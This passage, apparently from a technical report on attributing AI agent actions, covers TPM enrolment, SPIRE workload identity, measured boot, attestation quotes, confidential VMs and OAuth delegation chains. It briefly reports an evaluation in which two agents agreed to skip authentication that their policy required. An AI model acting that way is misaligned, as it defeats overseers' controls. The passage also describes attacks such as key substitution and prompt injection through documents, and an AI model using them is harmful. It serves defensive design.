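The instance signs its own actions with the matching private key. The TPM now makes 200 signatures in four minutes instead of 12,000, and an auditor can follow each action through the instance's certificate to the server's TPM. The auditor still has to trust that the software that requested $C_i$ put the right name in it.

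Large companies more often use SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone), an open standard for naming running software, together with SPIRE, the program that issues the credentials. A SPIFFE name looks like a web address, for example `spiffe://example.com/agents/cleanup`. An SVID, which can be a certificate or a signed token, carries the name. It is a workload identity, meaning a short-lived credential for running software rather than a person.

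SPIRE runs a background program on every machine. SPIRE's documentation calls this program an agent, but it is not an AI agent. When `build-12` joins, the program has to show a central SPIRE server which machine it is on. It can do this with the TPM, using credential activation. SPIRE also accepts a cloud provider's statement about the machine or a one-time token, so a company can use SPIRE without a hardware-backed key.

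The operator registers in advance which programs may have which names. When a copy of A starts, it contacts the background program on its own machine, which looks up facts about the process: the operating-system user it runs as, its service account in Kubernetes (a system for running containers), the hash of its container image, or data about the cloud machine. If these match the registration, the background program generates a key pair, gets a certificate from the central server and passes both to A. It renews them before they expire, which by default happens after an hour. Otsuka and colleagues explain that a rogue process on the same machine therefore cannot get A's credential just by requesting it.

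They also report that the payments company Block runs SPIFFE in production, alongside related standards for passing identity and permissions between services. This is good evidence that the approach works at scale. It doesn't tell us how well the credentials would hold up in a dispute over who deleted a database, because the evidence gets weaker at every step between the TPM and the action:

- After `build-12` has joined, the background program typically authenticates with a key held in software. Somebody who copied that key could pose as the machine for a while.
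- The central server signs A's certificate, and the TPM does not. Whoever controls the server can issue A's name to any key they like.
- The background program relies on the operating system to describe the process. An intruder with full control of `build-12` can make another program look like A.
- A's private key sits in ordinary memory. A thief could copy it and use it elsewhere until the certificate expires.
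- Copies of A that match the same registration get the same SPIFFE name.

The last problem is easy to fix by recording the certificate serial number in the log, because each copy has its own key and serial number even though the copies share a SPIFFE name. The token form of an SVID is worse for attribution than the certificate form, because it is a bearer credential.

To link a signature to a particular chip, the investigator also needs the central server's records of which machine requested the certificate and how that machine joined. The company should keep those records for as long as it keeps the action logs. It can also put the central server's signing key in an HSM, which stops a thief from copying the key but doesn't stop a dishonest administrator from using it.

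Even a perfect SPIRE deployment identifies only the process, not what it will do. Otsuka and colleagues call this authenticating "the container and not the content". If someone changes A's instructions through a document it reads, the SVID does not change.

### One identity per chip: the Agent Identity Registry

Drake's draft takes almost the opposite approach to SPIRE. It proposes a single worldwide registry in which a physical chip can only ever back one agent identity. The main aim is to prevent Sybil attacks, in which somebody creates thousands of agents that appear to be independent. At the top level, every extra identity would require another physical device.

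Agents can enrol at one of five levels. "Sovereign" identities use a key in a physical TPM, and "portable" ones use a key on a smart card or USB security key. "Enclave" and "virtual" identities use keys held in places such as the Secure Enclave, cloud key services and virtual TPMs (which a cloud provider creates in software). "Declared" identities use an ordinary software key. Enclave and virtual keys may be very well protected, but their operators can create as many as they like, so the draft doesn't count them as scarce.

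Counting chips is tricky because a TPM often has several certified EKs for different algorithms, and a registry that doesn't account for this could give the TPM's owner one identity for each. The May version used credential activation, which Drake replaced in October with authenticated creation. In the new procedure, the registrar (the company enrolling the agent) encrypts a random value to the certified EK. The TPM uses that value to open a protected session, in which the registrar has the TPM recreate the EK from the standard template and then create the AK. The TPM authenticates both responses with a key derived from the random value, which only the TPM with the right EK could have decrypted. If the recreated EK doesn't match the certificate, enrolment fails, so a chip gets one identity whichever certificate its owner presents.

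This design looks sound, but Drake has measured it only in a proof of concept on four TPMs, and his own registrar doesn't use it yet. The applicant's software also has to check each command before submitting it, because the session could authorise other commands in the same part of the TPM.

Several features of the draft would help with attribution. Each agent gets a permanent random identifier, such as `id-qkckh-xxtcw-cxbvp-gpskg`, which services must record in their audit logs instead of a readable nickname that might later lapse. Access tokens should last about five minutes, and an agent needs a fresh signature from its enrolled key to get each one. In one of the two ways of using a token, the agent also signs every request, including a digest of the body. This signature would cover the SQL statement in a database request, which a DPoP proof leaves out.

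But the draft is a poor fit for 200 short-lived agents on one server. `build-12` has one TPM, so it can normally support only one sovereign identity. The company could buy 200 USB keys or enrol the agents at a lower level. It could also register the server and use its key to certify short-lived keys, but then the registered identity would really be the server's. The design would suit a robot, or one important agent with its own machine, much better.

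An agent can move between machines because its identity can have several devices, and any active device can authorise another. Agent A could enrol all ten of the company's servers and keep the same identifier on each, but their chips could then never support another agent's identity. A could not move to a cloud machine that has only a virtual TPM, because an identity can never move to a weaker group of levels. It can move to a stronger group, but this permanently disables its old keys.

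Companies that reschedule their agents every few minutes will probably find this unworkable. They would do better to tie each machine to its chip, tie each instance to its machine for as long as it runs, and treat "agent A" as a name the company assigns.

The proposal is also at an early stage. It is an individual submission that the Internet Engineering Task Force has not adopted, and the body that would govern the registry doesn't exist yet. Drake runs 1id.com, the first registrar, so he has an interest in the proposal's success. His reference registry can create and check identities, but it does not yet implement the draft's other identity commands, such as those for replacing devices.

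### Rotating, revoking and replacing keys

Short-lived certificates make key rotation mostly automatic. Each copy of A gets a new key every hour or so, and the old one expires. The company still has to keep the old public keys and certificates, because an auditor can't check last year's signatures without them. For the same reason, Drake's registry would keep every retired key permanently.

Revocation is harder to get right. Suppose someone steals a developer's laptop at 13:50, the company revokes its certificate at 14:20, and the certificate would have expired at 15:00. A service that doesn't check for revocation will accept the thief's requests for another 40 minutes. Drake's five-minute tokens would shorten that delay, as would certificates that last ten minutes instead of an hour. Signatures made between 13:50 and 14:20 are a separate problem for the investigator, because the certificate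 was still valid but the developer no longer had the laptop. A revocation record should therefore include both the time of the revocation and the time from which the key is suspect. Signatures from before 13:50 are still good evidence if something other than the thief's own timestamp shows when they were made.

In a company's own system, an administrator can revoke A's certificate whether or not A cooperates. Drake's May version similarly let a registrar decommission an identity or revoke a device. The October version removes that power, and only a signature from one of the agent's active keys can now disable a device or retire the identity. This protects agents from a registrar that abuses its power, but it causes a problem when an intruder controls the agent's machine. Under the draft's rules, the intruder could use A's key to add a device of their own and disable the original, taking over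 the identity permanently, though other services could still refuse to deal with it. An optional "sponsor hold" would block such changes until the registrar released them, and a company using this system would be wise to turn it on.

A TPM's keys are lost with its motherboard, and nobody can restore them from a backup. After a repair, the company has to enrol the new chip and record that it replaced the old one. In an in-house system, an administrator can approve this in a few minutes. The same administrator could also assign A's name to a different machine, so the approval needs its own log entry. Under Drake's rules, nobody has that power. A replacement needs a signature from another device that the agent enrolled earlier, and an agent that loses its only device loses control of its identity. This is deliberate, because otherwise an attacker could take over the identity by claiming to have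 lost a device and enrolling a new one.

### Mistakes at enrolment

An error at enrolment can be worse than a stolen key, because every later check will succeed. If a technician mixes up the servers `build-12` and `build-13` in the inventory, everything `build-12` does will be logged under `build-13`, with valid signatures. The company can fix this by issuing new certificates and adding a dated correction. It shouldn't rewrite the old entries, because a reader couldn't then tell a correction from a cover-up.

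Drake's registry never releases a reservation, so if a registrar enrolled a chip with the wrong key, the chip's owner could never enrol it properly. Buyers of second-hand servers could be unable to enrol their chips for the same reason. A dishonest registrar could also present software keys as hardware-backed ones, and the registry would detect this only if two enrolments used the same chip identifier. Drake acknowledges this in the draft and relies on accreditation and audits.

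Keeping the evidence from enrolment makes errors easier to find, but it will not settle every dispute. Anyone can recheck the manufacturer's certificate and the AK's signed statement about the new key years later. A saved transcript of credential activation is convincing only to someone who already trusts whoever ran the enrolment, because the authority chose the secret $s$ and could have written down the right answer without any TPM taking part. The same is true of authenticated creation, where the registrar knows the session key. If the company expects to rely on A's signatures in a dispute with a customer or supplier, it should have an independent party carry out the enrolment, or at least choose the challenge and check the reply.

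## Showing which software and model used the key

Suppose agent A now has its own key in the TPM on `build-12`, and the request to delete the `orders` database carried a valid signature from that key. The signature narrows the search from fifteen users of a role to one machine. It doesn't show that A's approved harness requested the signature, because the TPM can't distinguish A from an intruder's script or detect that someone has swapped A's model.

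One remedy is to have the harness check itself. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a simulated design for agents that work across organisations, includes a monitor that does this just before the model runs. The monitor compares the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt (the harness's standing instructions to the model) with values recorded at setup, and stops the run if anything differs. This would catch a careless change to A's instructions, but it would not stop an intruder who controls the process, because the comparison happens inside that process and nothing signs the result. The design also doesn't measure program files, containers or the host machine.

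Malicious software that takes over a machine can also stop the machine from reporting it. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* calls this the "Lying Endpoint" problem. Its remedy, described for routers and similar equipment, is to measure each piece of software before it runs.

### Measured boot

When `build-12` starts, its firmware hashes the boot loader before launching it. The boot loader then hashes the operating system's kernel before launching that. Each stage writes the hash to an event log and also sends it to the TPM, which adds it to a Platform Configuration Register (PCR). Software cannot simply write a value of its choice into one of these registers. It can only "extend" the register, which means that the TPM joins the old value and the new measurement end to end and hashes the result:

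$$\text{new value} = H(\text{old value} \,\|\, \text{measurement})$$

The registers used for booting normally start at zero, and only a restart resets them. If the loader's measurement is $L$ and the kernel's is $K$, the register ends up holding $H(H(0 \,\|\, L) \,\|\, K)$.

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so here is the same procedure with a toy function. It multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits. The loader's measurement is 12 and the kernel's is 45.

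| What loads | After the first component | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| Loader (12), then kernel (45) | 12 | 7 × 12 + 45 = 129, so **29** |
| Kernel (45), then loader (12) | 45 | 7 × 45 + 12 = 327, so **27** |
| Loader (12), then an altered kernel (46) | 12 | 7 × 12 + 46 = 130, so **30** |

Changing either the order or the content changes the final value. But the toy function isn't secure enough for a TPM. Once the altered kernel is running, it could extend the register with 19, and since 7 × 30 + 19 = 229, the register would return to 29, the value for the unaltered kernel. With SHA-256, finding a measurement that does this should be infeasible. Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers* that the TPM uses a one-way hash so that nobody can remove a measurement. The altered kernel therefore can't remove the entry that the loader made before launching it.

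The scheme has a weak point at the start, because nothing runs before the first piece of firmware that could measure it. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that if the first measurement is unreliable, the whole chain is in doubt. The TPM also accepts whatever measurements the other components send, without inspecting any software itself.

The chain of measurements made during boot doesn't include A, because A starts after booting finishes. Linux can continue the chain with its Integrity Measurement Architecture, which hashes programs as they start and extends a separate register with the hashes. But if A's harness is written in Python, the program that starts is the Python interpreter, which is the same for every Python program on the server. The company therefore has to configure Linux to measure the harness's scripts, prompt files and tool definitions as well. Fedorkow and colleagues leave containers,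 virtual machines and continuous checks of running memory out of scope, and an agent may well depend on at least one of these.

Even a complete log of everything that started on `build-12` doesn't show which program called the TPM. The company can narrow this down somewhat by configuring the TPM to allow use of A's key only when chosen registers hold approved values. Someone who restarted the server with their own kernel then couldn't use the key, but any two programs running on the approved kernel could still both use it.

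### Quotes, nonces and reference values

To report its registers, the TPM produces a quote, which is a statement signed with the attestation key from enrolment. According to *TPM2 Quote*, a tutorial, the quote contains a hash of the chosen registers' values (not the values themselves) and a field for extra data. A checker on another machine uses it like this:

1. It sends `build-12` a nonce, an unpredictable number that it has never used before, and the server has the TPM put this in the extra-data field.
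2. It receives the quote, the register values and the event log, then checks the signature and the nonce.
3. It replays the log by applying the extend rule to each entry, and checks that the results match the register values and that their hash matches the one in the quote.
4. It compares the log entries with reference values, which are the measurements of approved software.

The log does not need its own signature, because if an intruder deleted an entry, replaying the log would give a different register value. The log matters more than the registers, since a single register can combine thousands of measurements and its final value is meaningless without a list of them.

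A match with a reference value shows that the software had the same bytes as an approved version, which may still have bugs. If the list of reference values is out of date, a routine upgrade of A's harness looks the same as an attack.

The nonce stops someone from replaying last week's quote, because the TPM can only sign a quote containing the nonce after the nonce exists. The measurements may be much older than the quote. On a server that has run for three weeks, the kernel's measurement is three weeks old. These older measurements can help an investigator. Quotes also contain a count of the TPM's restarts, so if quotes from 02:00 and 02:30 have the same count, the 02:30 log covers everything measured before the deletion at 02:14. The log would not include changes an intruder made to a running program's memory without loading a new file.

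The nonce is less useful months later. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), an Internet-Draft on proving which model answered a request, points out that a nonce shows freshness only to the party that issued it. An auditor who wasn't involved has to trust that party's account of when it chose the nonce.

### Who checks the evidence

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published as RFC 9334, supply the standard vocabulary for all this. They define four main roles:

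- The **attester** produces evidence about itself. Here this is `build-12`.
- The **verifier** appraises the evidence and issues an attestation result.
- The **relying party** uses that result to make a decision. This could be the database service deciding whether to accept A's request, or an investigator deciding whether to believe the log.
- The **endorser** vouches for the attester's ability to produce honest evidence. This is usually the manufacturer, such as the maker of the TPM.

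The evidence can take two routes. In the "passport" model, `build-12` gets a result from the verifier and presents it to the database service, perhaps several times. In the "background-check" model, the service receives the raw evidence and forwards it to the verifier. A company that wants to attribute individual actions may prefer background checks, because the service can require fresh evidence for a dangerous request like a deletion.

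The company can use the Entity Attestation Token (EAT) as a common format. In *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues define it as a signed set of claims about a device or piece of software. Their simplest example contains a nonce, a device identifier, a manufacturer's number and the name and version of an operating system. The standard sets no minimum level of security and allows ordinary software to protect the signing key. A valid token may therefore not be backed by hardware, and a verifier has to check whose key signed it.

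*EAT Measured Component* (Frost, 2026) adds a standard way to list measured components in a token. Claims designed for AI are less settled. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) proposes claims about the integrity of a model's parameters and the origin of its training data, but it is an individual draft, and the February version was due to expire in August.

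RFC 9334 lets one organisation hold several roles, so A's owner could run the attester and the verifier and also maintain the list of reference values. That may be adequate for catching intruders, but it is much weaker in a dispute with a customer, because a dishonest operator could add a doctored harness to that list or issue a passing result for evidence that failed. An outside verifier with its own nonces and copy of the reference values makes both much harder.

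A company that can't justify the cost of an outside verifier should at least keep the raw evidence: the quote, event log, nonce, certificates and reference values in force that day. An outsider can then repeat most of the checks, which would be impossible if the company kept only a log entry recording that attestation passed.

Ordinary code, rather than an agent, should also enforce the result. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite an evaluation by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which two agents, in one run, agreed to skip authentication in one direction even though their stated policy required it. The evaluators thought the language models had treated the policy as negotiable.

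### Sokolov's experiment: tying an action to a machine's state

A signed log entry about the deletion and a quote from `build-12` are separate pieces of evidence, so someone could pair a false entry with a genuine quote. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested a way to link the two by putting a digest of the action's outcome into the quote.

Sokolov, a researcher at the Tyche Institute in Tallinn, calls the log entry an action evidence package. It is a signed record of what the agent did, who or what authorised it, and the outcome. He compares it to an aircraft logbook, which the crew may keep honestly and carefully but which still depends on them. Attestation is closer to a flight recorder, which another party builds and seals.

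The experiment was small and ran on a single workstation. Sokolov used swtpm, a program that imitates a TPM, and simulated a boot by extending registers 0 to 3. Register 3 represented the model, but he didn't hash a model file. He extended the register with a labelled digest that stood in for one. He then made up an action record, hashed its outcome and put the digest into the quote's extra-data field together with a fresh nonce. In simplified form:

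$$q = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_{AK},\ H(\text{register digest},\ H(\text{outcome}),\ \text{nonce}))$$

A small checking program took the place of a full verifier. It checked the signature, the extra data and the register values in four cases:

| What the checker received | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A quote from the good state, with a fresh nonce | Attested | The signature was valid and the registers matched |
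| A quote after a different digest went into register 3, as if someone had swapped the model | Contested | The signature was valid but the registers did not match |
| The original quote again, in reply to a new nonce | Expired | The nonce was wrong |
| The original quote with a forged outcome | Rejected, with no verdict | The outcome did not match the quote |

Sokolov combines these platform verdicts with a separate verdict on permission, based on the action record and the operator's policy. An action can be authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate, and the platform can be attested, contested or expired, which gives nine pairs. He considers "authorised, contested" the most interesting failure. In A's case, it would mean that B's permission was valid but `build-12` had loaded something other than the approved model, and an ordinary log would show nothing wrong. The experiment covered only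 three of the nine pairs because its made-up action was always authorised.

He lists five limits:

- The TPM was emulated, so the results are no evidence about real hardware.
- The checking program did not examine a manufacturer's endorsements or produce results in a standard format.
- The action record was synthetic.
- The match between his verdicts and the draft standards for attestation results is provisional.
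- He tested only one way of reaching each verdict, and the "swapped model" was just a different digest.

The work's main limitations are the missing hardware and the missing model file. Sokolov describes it as a feasibility demonstration and says the next step is a study with a real TPM or trusted execution environment, a full verifier and a properly measured model. He offers the scripts and results on request.

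All four results follow from how hashes and signatures work, so none is surprising. Putting application data into a signed report is also an established technique, according to the paper. The experiment's contribution is to show that existing open-source tools can fit an agent's action record into a standard quote.

In a real deployment, it would be better to record the model in its own register, because register 3 conventionally holds the configuration of add-in devices and the server's firmware might extend it too. The verifier would probably also need to keep its old nonces to tell a harmless delay from a forgery, because the stale quote and the forged outcome both fail on the same extra-data field.

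The more serious gap is that the TPM signs whatever outcome digest it receives. Sokolov's forgery test covers changes made to the outcome after the quote exists. If a malicious program on the server submitted a false outcome beforehand, the TPM would produce a valid quote that matched it. The reliability of the binding therefore depends on the measurements of every program that can request a quote.

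### Confidential virtual machines and GPUs

That could be a lot of programs on a server with 200 agents. A confidential virtual machine reduces the number. It is a trusted execution environment large enough to hold a whole virtual machine, and Intel (TDX), AMD (SEV-SNP) and Arm (CCA) each have a version. The processor isolates the virtual machine's memory from the host's operating system and the cloud provider's administrators, unless someone has physically defeated its protections. The signed report contains the caller's nonce and a hash of the virtual machine's initial code and configuration.

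If A runs alone in a confidential virtual machine, the attestation report covers little besides A's software. If A also generates its signing key inside that machine and the report includes the public key, any signature from that key came from that machine, as long as the approved software never releases the key.

As at enrolment, the verifier must compare the attested key with the key the machine uses. *Key Attestation for Entity Attestation Tokens (EAT)* (Reddy, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) describes a key substitution attack, in which a machine presents a genuine report from a protected environment but signs with a key kept elsewhere. In the draft, the attestation token carries the public key, and the verifier checks that it matches the key that signed the certificate request or authenticated the connection.

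The processor's report also covers only the software present at launch. Omega, the system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), covers later software by running a virtual TPM inside the confidential virtual machine. The processor measures a small monitor program before launch. Omega then measures each further component as it loads, records the measurement in the virtual TPM and compares it with a reference value stored in the monitor. The boot stops if they don't match. The cloud provider could tamper with a virtual TPM that it ran outside the virtual machine.

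Large models usually run on a GPU, which the processor's report does not cover. Poirier and Fossati (2025), in *An EAT Profile for Device Attestation*, explain that a virtual machine needs evidence of the GPU's identity, firmware and configuration before it can trust the device. Omega gets a signed report from the GPU and sets up a secure channel to it. When a user sends a nonce, Omega includes it in the processor's report, along with a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of a public key for the connection. The user can then check that the two reports belong together and that the GPU's report is not a valid report from some other GPU.

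A GPU's attestation report describes the device but not the model running on it, so software in the virtual machine has to hash the model's weights. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the weights once at startup and reuses the digest for every answer. This is sensible because hashing a 140 GB file at 2 GB per second takes 70 seconds, too long to repeat for each request. The system then signs a statement linking the model's digest, the inputs and the system prompt to the output. A verifier has to trust the measured software not to change the weights in memory after hashing them.

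Without measurements like these, the company has only documents to show which software and model used the key. Otsuka and colleagues note that a model card, the usual description of a model's training and intended uses, provides no cryptographic link to the deployed model.

Tools are harder to measure if A can load new ones while it works. Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest fixing the set of tools at the start of each session and including it in the initial measurement, though they present this as speculation, not a design ready for use. They also warn that individually approved tools could be dangerous in combination. For example, an agent allowed to read customer records and send email could leak the records.

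No version of this attestation covers A's behaviour. If a program always follows the same path, knowing its code is largely enough to predict what it will do. A's next action also depends on what it reads, and Kurtz and Krawiecka regard closing the gap between attesting software and attesting behaviour as an open research problem.

### When an outside provider runs the model

Many companies use a model that an outside provider runs. They can attest everything on their own side, including the harness, system prompt, tools, the request they sent and the response they received. The response names the model, but that name is only the provider's claim, and the company's attestation doesn't verify it.

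This is often enough for attribution. If A's harness received a call to delete `orders` and carried it out, the company's own records can show that A's software sent the deletion request. The model's identity matters more if the company claims the provider silently switched to a worse model, or if the provider denies sending that response.

To settle such a dispute, the provider would have to supply evidence. Tsyrulnikov's draft proposes that software inside the provider's trusted execution environment sign a receipt for each answer, with hashes of the model, the request, the response and the environment's attestation report. He also sorts the receipt's contents by how far a customer can check them:

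| Item in the receipt | What the customer can do |
|---|---|
| Request and response hashes | Recompute them from saved copies |
| Model hash | Compare it with a known reference hash |
| Measurements of the environment | Check them against the processor's signed report |
| Model name, version and time of the answer | Only take the provider's word for them |

A customer of a closed model cannot hash its weights, but the model hash can still show that today's model is the same one that answered last month, or the one that an independent auditor examined, if the auditor published the hash. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) similarly uses attestation to let others check a model that stays private. It cautions that the evidence depends on the environment's design, an up-to-date list of approved measurements and the hardware vendor's attestation service.

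Tsyrulnikov notes that the hash alone doesn't prove that the environment loaded those files, so the customer also needs to know that the measured software loads the model it hashes. Providers may also compress a model's numbers or otherwise optimise it after loading, so the calculation can differ slightly from what the stored files would give. The receipt covers only the processor's environment, and the draft forbids presenting it as evidence about a GPU. The draft is an individual proposal, and its reference implementation, from Tsyrulnikov's company Cyntrisec, is at the demonstration stage.

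### Provenance and reproduction

Suppose the company has a good receipt for the output that led to the deletion, and an investigator now feeds the same input to the same model to see whether it produces that output again. It may well not. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the model had a 2% chance of writing `orders` where it should have written `test_orders`, then the chance that ten reruns would all get it right is

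$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$$

The investigator might conclude that somebody forged the record, when the record was correct and the model had simply made a rare mistake.

Sokolov's binding shows which machine state accompanied a particular outcome, regardless of how the model generated its text. He distinguishes this from showing that the model would produce the same output again, which would also require the operator to measure the sampling settings and the state of the random number generator when the answer began.

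Even then, the arithmetic has to match exactly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. GPUs split long sums among many processing units and may combine the parts in a different order each time. Even a difference this small can change the output if two words are almost equally likely. Sokolov thinks exact reproduction is possible only with a fixed numerical setup, and Tsyrulnikov says production systems generally don't reproduce outputs bit for bit. A receipt could list the random seed, but the customer usually couldn't confirm that the provider had used it.

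Attribution doesn't normally require reproducing the model's output. The company needs to show that this output reached A's harness and led to the deletion, and a rerun that gives a different answer doesn't contradict that. Reproduction would help most when an operator is suspected of inserting text that the model never wrote, because an outsider could check for this without trusting the operator's software. Since that check is rarely possible, the company should keep the full text of each input and output along with the signed digests. If it keeps only the digests and the model can't produce the text again, nobody will be able to find out what A read or wrote before it deleted the database.

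## Recording who authorised the agent

Suppose the company can now show that agent A's approved software requested the deletion of the `orders` database. It still has to show that engineer B allowed the deletion. Evidence from the TPM on `build-12` can't establish that, because the permission came from B. Somebody has to record B's permission when B gives it, in a form that can be sent with A's request.

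### Two tokens for one deletion

An OAuth access token is often a JSON Web Token, which is a short list of statements (called claims) with an authorisation server's signature. In simplified form, A might present this one to the database:

```
{
  "iss": "company-auth",
  "aud": "orders-db",
  "sub": "engineer-b",
  "scope": "orders.delete",
  "exp": "02:20"
}
```

Here `iss` is the server that issued the token, `aud` is the service it is meant for, and `sub` (the subject) is the person whose rights it carries. Nothing in the token refers to A. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls this impersonation, in which A is "indistinguishable" from B to the database. This is safer than lending A a login, because the token covers one kind of action and soon expires, but the log entry still names B instead of A.

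In delegation, A acts for B under its own name. The token has one more claim:

```
{
  "iss": "company-auth",
  "aud": "orders-db",
  "sub": "engineer-b",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-a" },
  "scope": "orders.delete",
  "exp": "02:20"
}
```

The `act` claim identifies the actor, so the database can log that A deleted the data using authority from B.

To get this token, A sends the authorisation server a subject token that represents B and an actor token that represents A. If A sends only the subject token, the result can only be impersonation. Even when A sends both, the server's policy determines whether the new token names A, so the company should check the tokens its server issues. B's token can include a `may_act` claim that lists who may act for B. The server can use this claim to refuse an agent that has a copy of B's token but is not listed.

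The exchange happens once and creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If B withdraws permission at 02:05, a token A obtained at 02:00 may keep working until 02:20 unless the company has built a way to pass the revocation on. An investigator who finds that the token was valid at 02:14 therefore can't assume that B's permission was still in force then.

### Adding a sub-agent

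Now suppose A starts a helper to do the deletion, and the helper exchanges A's token for its own. The server can nest one `act` claim inside another:

```
"sub": "engineer-b",
"act": {
  "sub": "cleanup-helper",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-a" }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and the most deeply nested is the earliest. This chain therefore runs from B to A to the helper. An agent that exchanges its own token twice may appear twice, so the chain can contain more names than agents.

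The database can use the authorisation server's public key to check that the server issued exactly this token. It can also check that the token is meant for this database and hasn't expired, and it may be able to check that the helper holds a particular key. It cannot check that A gave the helper this task or that B gave the task to A. It has to rely on the server for both, and the server's only evidence may have been that the helper presented A's token.

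Jones and colleagues call earlier actors "informational only" and require services to ignore them when deciding whether to allow a request. This rule is sensible for access control but less satisfactory for attribution, because the earlier actors are often the ones an investigator wants to know about.

Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles one step of delegation well but lacks a way to chain several. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a draft by Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (June 2026), proposes one. It distinguishes declared chains, where the authorisation server asserts the history, from verified chains, where each actor also signs a proof of its own step and a running digest links the proofs. With a verified chain, an auditor could check that A's key signed the step at which A passed the work on. This only works if somebody keeps the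 proofs. A thief with A's key could also still sign for A.

### Making a stolen token useless

A token that names B, A and the helper may still be a bearer credential, so anyone who finds it in a crash report can use it, and the database will log the helper. Proof-of-possession prevents this by tying the token to a key. DPoP does it in four steps:

1. When A requests a token, it includes a public key and a signature made with the matching private key.
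2. The authorisation server puts a hash of the public key, called a thumbprint, into the token.
3. For each request to the database, A signs a fresh proof that includes the web address, the type of request and a unique identifier.
4. The database hashes the public key that came with the proof, compares the result with the thumbprint in the token, and checks the signature.

If $t$ is the thumbprint in the token, the database accepts the request only when

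$$H(pk_{\text{proof}}) = t \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Verify}(pk_{\text{proof}},\, H(\text{proof}),\, \sigma) = \text{accept}$$

A thief who signs with a different key fails the thumbprint comparison. If the thief sends A's public key instead, the signature check fails, because the thief can't sign with A's private key.

The other common method is mutual TLS, in which both ends present certificates when they open an encrypted connection. The token contains a hash of A's certificate, so it works only on a connection that A's key helped to set up. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, warn that proxies and load balancers often end one connection and start another, so the service may not receive A's certificate. A DPoP proof can pass through a proxy because it is part of the request.

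Neither method requires hardware, so A's private key could be in a file beside the token. Like DPoP, mutual TLS leaves the SQL statement unsigned, because it uses A's key to sign only the connection setup. For important deletions, the company could add a signature over the whole request. Kasselman and colleagues describe a standard way to do this for web requests, in which the signature covers a digest of the content.

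### The Agent Authenticator

The record of B's permission still comes from the authorisation server, whose administrator could invent it. The design in *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) has B sign the permission personally.

The design is based on passkeys. A passkey is a key pair for one website, often held in secure hardware on a person's phone or laptop. The browser determines which site is asking, so a fake site can't obtain a signature that works on the real one. Agents can't use passkeys themselves, because a person must make a gesture each time.

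In Ganesan's design, a background program called the authenticator signs for the agent. It runs outside the agent's account or sandbox, and neither the model nor any program that the agent starts can read its keys. There are four kinds of key:

| Key | Where it is | What it signs | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver key | B's own passkey device | Permissions and approvals | Long-term |
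| Authenticator identity key | Secure hardware on A's machine | Statements identifying the authenticator | As long as the device or cloud environment |
| Agent credential key | The same hardware, one for each agent and service | A's requests to that service | Until B's permission expires or someone revokes it; in the cloud, one task |
| Evidence key | The same hardware | The authenticator's own records | Replaced periodically |

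Before A can use the database, the authenticator creates a credential key for that service and sends evidence of how the hardware protects the key. It then shows B a plain-language draft of a mandate that limits what A may do. The mandate identifies A's key by its thumbprint and lists the services and actions that B allows. It also specifies which actions need fresh approval, whether A may delegate, when it expires and the minimum level of hardware protection.

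B signs the mandate with an ordinary passkey. A passkey device signs whatever challenge a website sends, normally a random number. Here the challenge is the mandate's hash, so existing devices work unchanged. The database service then stores A's public key as a separate credential linked to B's account, and B can revoke that credential without changing B's own login.

Later, the model sends a request to delete some rows. The harness, which Ganesan calls the runtime, opens the connection and passes its address to the authenticator. The model never supplies this address. If a malicious document causes the model to try to log in to an imitation of the database, the authenticator has no key for that address and can't sign. The model can still do damage at a service that the mandate covers.

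If the mandate permits the action, the authenticator signs a structure that Ganesan calls AgentData. In shortened form:

$$\sigma_A = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_A,\ H(\text{destination},\ \text{challenge},\ H(\text{mandate}),\ \text{counter},\ \text{action},\ \text{flags}))$$

The database issues the challenge, which works only once. The counter rises with every signature, so a repeated or lower value suggests someone has cloned the key, and the service revokes the key. One flag means the action is within the mandate, and the other means a person approved this particular action.

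For an action on the mandate's approval list, such as deleting a whole table, the authenticator sends a summary to B's phone. B's passkey then signs the hash of that AgentData. The approval covers only that deletion and works the same way whether A runs on B's laptop or in a distant data centre.

After checking all of this, the service issues a short-lived token tied to A's key with DPoP. If the token also works for a second deletion before it expires, B's approval of one deletion could cover two. The service should therefore limit the token to the approved action and compare the incoming request with what B signed.

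A may pass work to a helper only if its mandate says so, and the helper gets a mandate of its own. If $M_A$ is the set of actions A may take and $M_h$ is the set for the helper, then

$$M_h \subseteq M_A$$

The same rule applies to services and expiry times, and the helper's mandate can't lower the required hardware protection. Authority therefore can't grow along the chain. However, the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a model may select the scope. The rule allows A to give its full permission to delete tables to a helper that only needs to read `test_orders`, because that permission is a subset of A's mandate.

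A valid mandate also doesn't show that B was entitled to grant it. A junior engineer's passkey can sign a mandate to delete the payroll database just as easily as the finance director's can. The company has to check the mandate against its own record of who may authorise what. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol for this check that uses the same versioned record of authority for agents and human delegates. It also notes that Google's Agent Payments Protocol already expresses a user's permission as signed mandates tied to the contents of a transaction, so the basic idea also appears outside Ganesan's paper.

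### Ganesan's five incidents

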